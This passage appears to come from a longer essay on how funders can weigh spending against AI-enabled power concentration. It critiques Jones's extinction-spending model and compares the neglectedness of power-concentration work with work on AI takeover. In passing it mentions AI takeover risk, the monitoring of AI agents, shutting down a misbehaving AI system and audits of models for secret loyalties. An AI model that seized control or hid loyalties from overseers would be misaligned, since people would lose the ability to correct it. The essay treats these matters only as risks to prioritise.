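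Shulman and Thornley argue more generally that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the distant future. They think a democratic government can't use the longtermist argument as a guide, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. A programme that passes a government's cost-benefit test could still be a poor choice for a donor if the same $10M would do more good elsewhere.

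### How much would Jones spend?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) presents the most explicit model of this kind for AI, although it concerns extinction. It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10M per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger comes within the next 10 to 20 years, Jones says, that could justify spending 5% to 10% of income a year, before adjusting for how well the spending works.

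In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that comes at the end of a period. The best division satisfies:

share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the answer is 1.8%.

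The full model also limits how much money can do. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. He places no value on future generations. The result is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. He then changes one input at a time:

| Input | Lower value: share of GDP | Higher value: share of GDP |
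|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 0.5%: 8.3% | 2%: 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $5M: 8.3% | $15M: 20.2% |
| Years until the risk arrives | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

Raising the effectiveness of the spending from 50% to 80% lowers the optimal amount from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed. How much a country should spend in total is therefore a different question from how much good the next dollar does.

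Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the other uncertain inputs from similar ranges. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was very low or spending did little. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. He apparently drew each input independently, so the simulations don't account for the possibility that higher risks are also harder to reduce.

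The main result is hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. In the model, income equals average consumption of $56,000, so spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $88,000, or 1.6 years of income. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10M per life.

The likely reason is a mix-up of units. The model seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years'. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile when the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety, and in the main case he calculates about $3 worth. If the units are wrong by a factor of ten, the first dollar buys only about 30 cents' worth, and the best amount to spend is zero. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he considers. Until someone resolves the discrepancy,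 it seems unwise to rely on the percentages, though the argument that a small risk to many valuable lives can justify a lot of spending doesn't depend on them.

### From extinction to the loss of political power

Jones's method applies to power concentration better than his numbers do. The main input to change is the value of life, because most people would probably survive. If power concentration is 6% as bad for people alive now as everyone dying, a 5% chance of it is as bad for them as a 0.3% chance of extinction. If a funder gives great weight to future generations and thinks lasting rule by a small group would destroy half of the future's value, they would treat the same 5% chance as a 2.5% chance of extinction.

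The price of $10M per life is based on how much people value small changes in their risk of death, and there is no comparable estimate for having a say in government. People have risked their lives for the right to vote, which suggests that some value it highly, but others give it up for a better job abroad. An analyst could leave out the value of having a say, which would undervalue the work, or make up a price for it.

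The effect of money may differ even more. In Jones's model, the first $10M, about 0.00003% of a year's US GDP, removes about 0.00001% of the risk. The illustrative programme against power concentration removes 0.09%, around 8,000 times as much. Jones's curve describes national-scale spending, where the first billion dollars works about as well as the hundredth, so a funder can learn little from it about a field of a few dozen people that may still have cheap opportunities. But if the first grants achieved as little as the curve implies, the programme would fail even the easy government test.

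More money can also only do so much against a human opponent. If a government doubles its budget for oversight, an ambitious president may respond by appointing loyal inspectors, whereas nobody is necessarily trying to undo an engineer's work on making an AI system safe. The president might also control the budget, so a calculation of how much the government should spend on stopping him may be of little use to the person who decides the spending.

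The RAND report *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025), by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, applies break-even reasoning to a wider range of AI disasters: industrial accidents, attacks on the scale of September 11 and human extinction. RAND describes it as a cost-benefit logic for working out what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Separating these three also helps with power concentration, because they have to succeed at different times. An audit can prevent a plot, but a plan for restoring elections after a coup is useful only if the plotters eventually lose power.

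In a 2026 paper for RAND, Jackson considers a milder future in which damaging AI accidents happen fairly regularly. He suggests that companies limit what their AI agents may do and monitor their behaviour, that infrastructure operators stay able to run without AI, and that data centres become able to stop one misbehaving system without shutting down the rest. He argues that countries that prepare well for such accidents could gain a strategic advantage.

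Some of these measures would also make a coup harder, which changes the break-even calculation. Suppose it costs $10M to install monitoring that prevents $8M of losses from ordinary accidents. A lower risk of power concentration then has to justify only the remaining $2M. With a 2% probability and the same $100M alternative, the break-even reduction falls from 0.10% to 0.02%. If preventing accidents alone saved more than $10M, the company should install the monitoring even if it thinks a coup is impossible. A grant would then be less useful, though, because the company may well pay for the monitoring itself.

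### How neglected does it have to be to compete with AI takeover?

With logarithmic returns, an extra person's value is proportional to:

probability × severity × share of the risk removed by doubling effort ÷ number of people already working on it

Work on power concentration is at least as good as work on AI takeover if its smaller number of people makes up for any disadvantage in the other three factors. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is 10% and its severity is 1. The last column shows how many times as many people must already work on AI takeover for the two to be equally good:

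| Probability of power concentration | Severity | Tractability compared with AI takeover | Ratio of people that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | Same | 2 |
| 2% | 0.5 | Same | 10 |
| 2% | 0.5 | Half | 20 |
| 2% | 0.1 | Half | 100 |
| 0.3% | 0.5 | Half | 133 |
| 0.3% | 0.1 | Half | 667 |

The earlier estimate was that 30 to 200 times as many people work on the most important challenges from AI as on power concentration. Not all of them work on AI takeover, so the ratio of people working on takeover to people working on power concentration is probably lower. In the first three rows, even a ratio of 30 would be enough to make work on power concentration the better choice. In the next two, the ratio would have to be near the top of the range. In the last row, work on AI takeover is better at any ratio in the range.

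These severities ignore pre-emption. If a human takeover would completely prevent the 10% chance of an AI takeover, a severity of 0.5 falls to a net severity of 0.4, and the ratio in the second row rises only from 10 to 12.5. But a severity of 0.1 falls to zero, and then no difference in neglectedness can make the work competitive. Anyone who uses a high probability of AI takeover to argue that the problem is important has to use the same probability here.

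Overlap between the fields can matter just as much. Suppose 36 people specialise in power concentration and 3,000 work on AI takeover, a ratio of 83. If a twentieth of the larger group's effort also helps against power concentration, that adds the equivalent of 150 specialists, and the ratio falls to 16. This would be enough in the second row but not in the third.

The answer also assumes logarithmic returns. If the value of an extra person instead falls with the square root of the field's size, having 100 times fewer people makes each extra person only 10 times more valuable, rather than 100 times. In the third row, an extra person would then do less good working on power concentration than on AI takeover, even with that advantage. Nobody knows how returns behave in a field this young, so a ratio that only just breaks even isn't enough reason to change careers.

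### Are invented numbers better than none?

One objection is that the arithmetic makes guesses look like knowledge. Nobody has measured the chance that a safeguard survives a power-hungry president, so an input of 50% is a guess. Someone who already wants to fund the work can choose inputs that give $11M per basis point, and a critic can choose inputs that give $370M. 80,000 Hours had a similar worry about its own scores, which Arden said suggested misleading precision.

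Jones's model shows how this can happen. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that spending should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310bn a year. Jones told him he couldn't give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we’re spending now". Readers will probably remember the $310bn, although Gilson also mentions that about a third of the simulations justified spending nothing.

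The same example also supports using numbers, though, because Jones published every input and anyone can check his result with a few lines of arithmetic. If he had written only that society should spend "far more" on AI risk, nobody could have noticed that the costs in his main case seem to exceed the benefits. A funder who refuses to use numbers still has to decide whether to spend $10M, and that decision relies on a view of the probability and the effect that nobody else can examine.

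An explicit model can also show that a disagreement doesn't matter. Suppose one adviser thinks the probability of a coup is 10% and that a $10M programme would reduce it by 0.01% in relative terms. Another thinks the probability is 0.5% and the relative reduction 0.2%. They disagree about how likely a coup is, but both think the programme costs $100M per basis point of risk reduction. If two other advisers agree on those inputs but one thinks a human takeover would prevent a much worse AI takeover, they should spend their time discussing that disagreement.

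This defence works only if people change the inputs and report what happens. A single figure such as "$56M per basis point" deserves most of the criticism. Even a careful model leaves things out, and this one omits what a funder learns from an early grant and the possibility that a researcher spends two years on a failed project and then has a much better idea.

Funders often don't need to estimate every input. If two groups propose to audit models for the same kind of secret loyalty, the probability and severity of power concentration multiply both estimates equally, so they don't affect which proposal is better. The funder only has to compare what the groups would achieve and what they would charge. She would need the more speculative estimates of probability and severity to compare either proposal with a project on pandemics.
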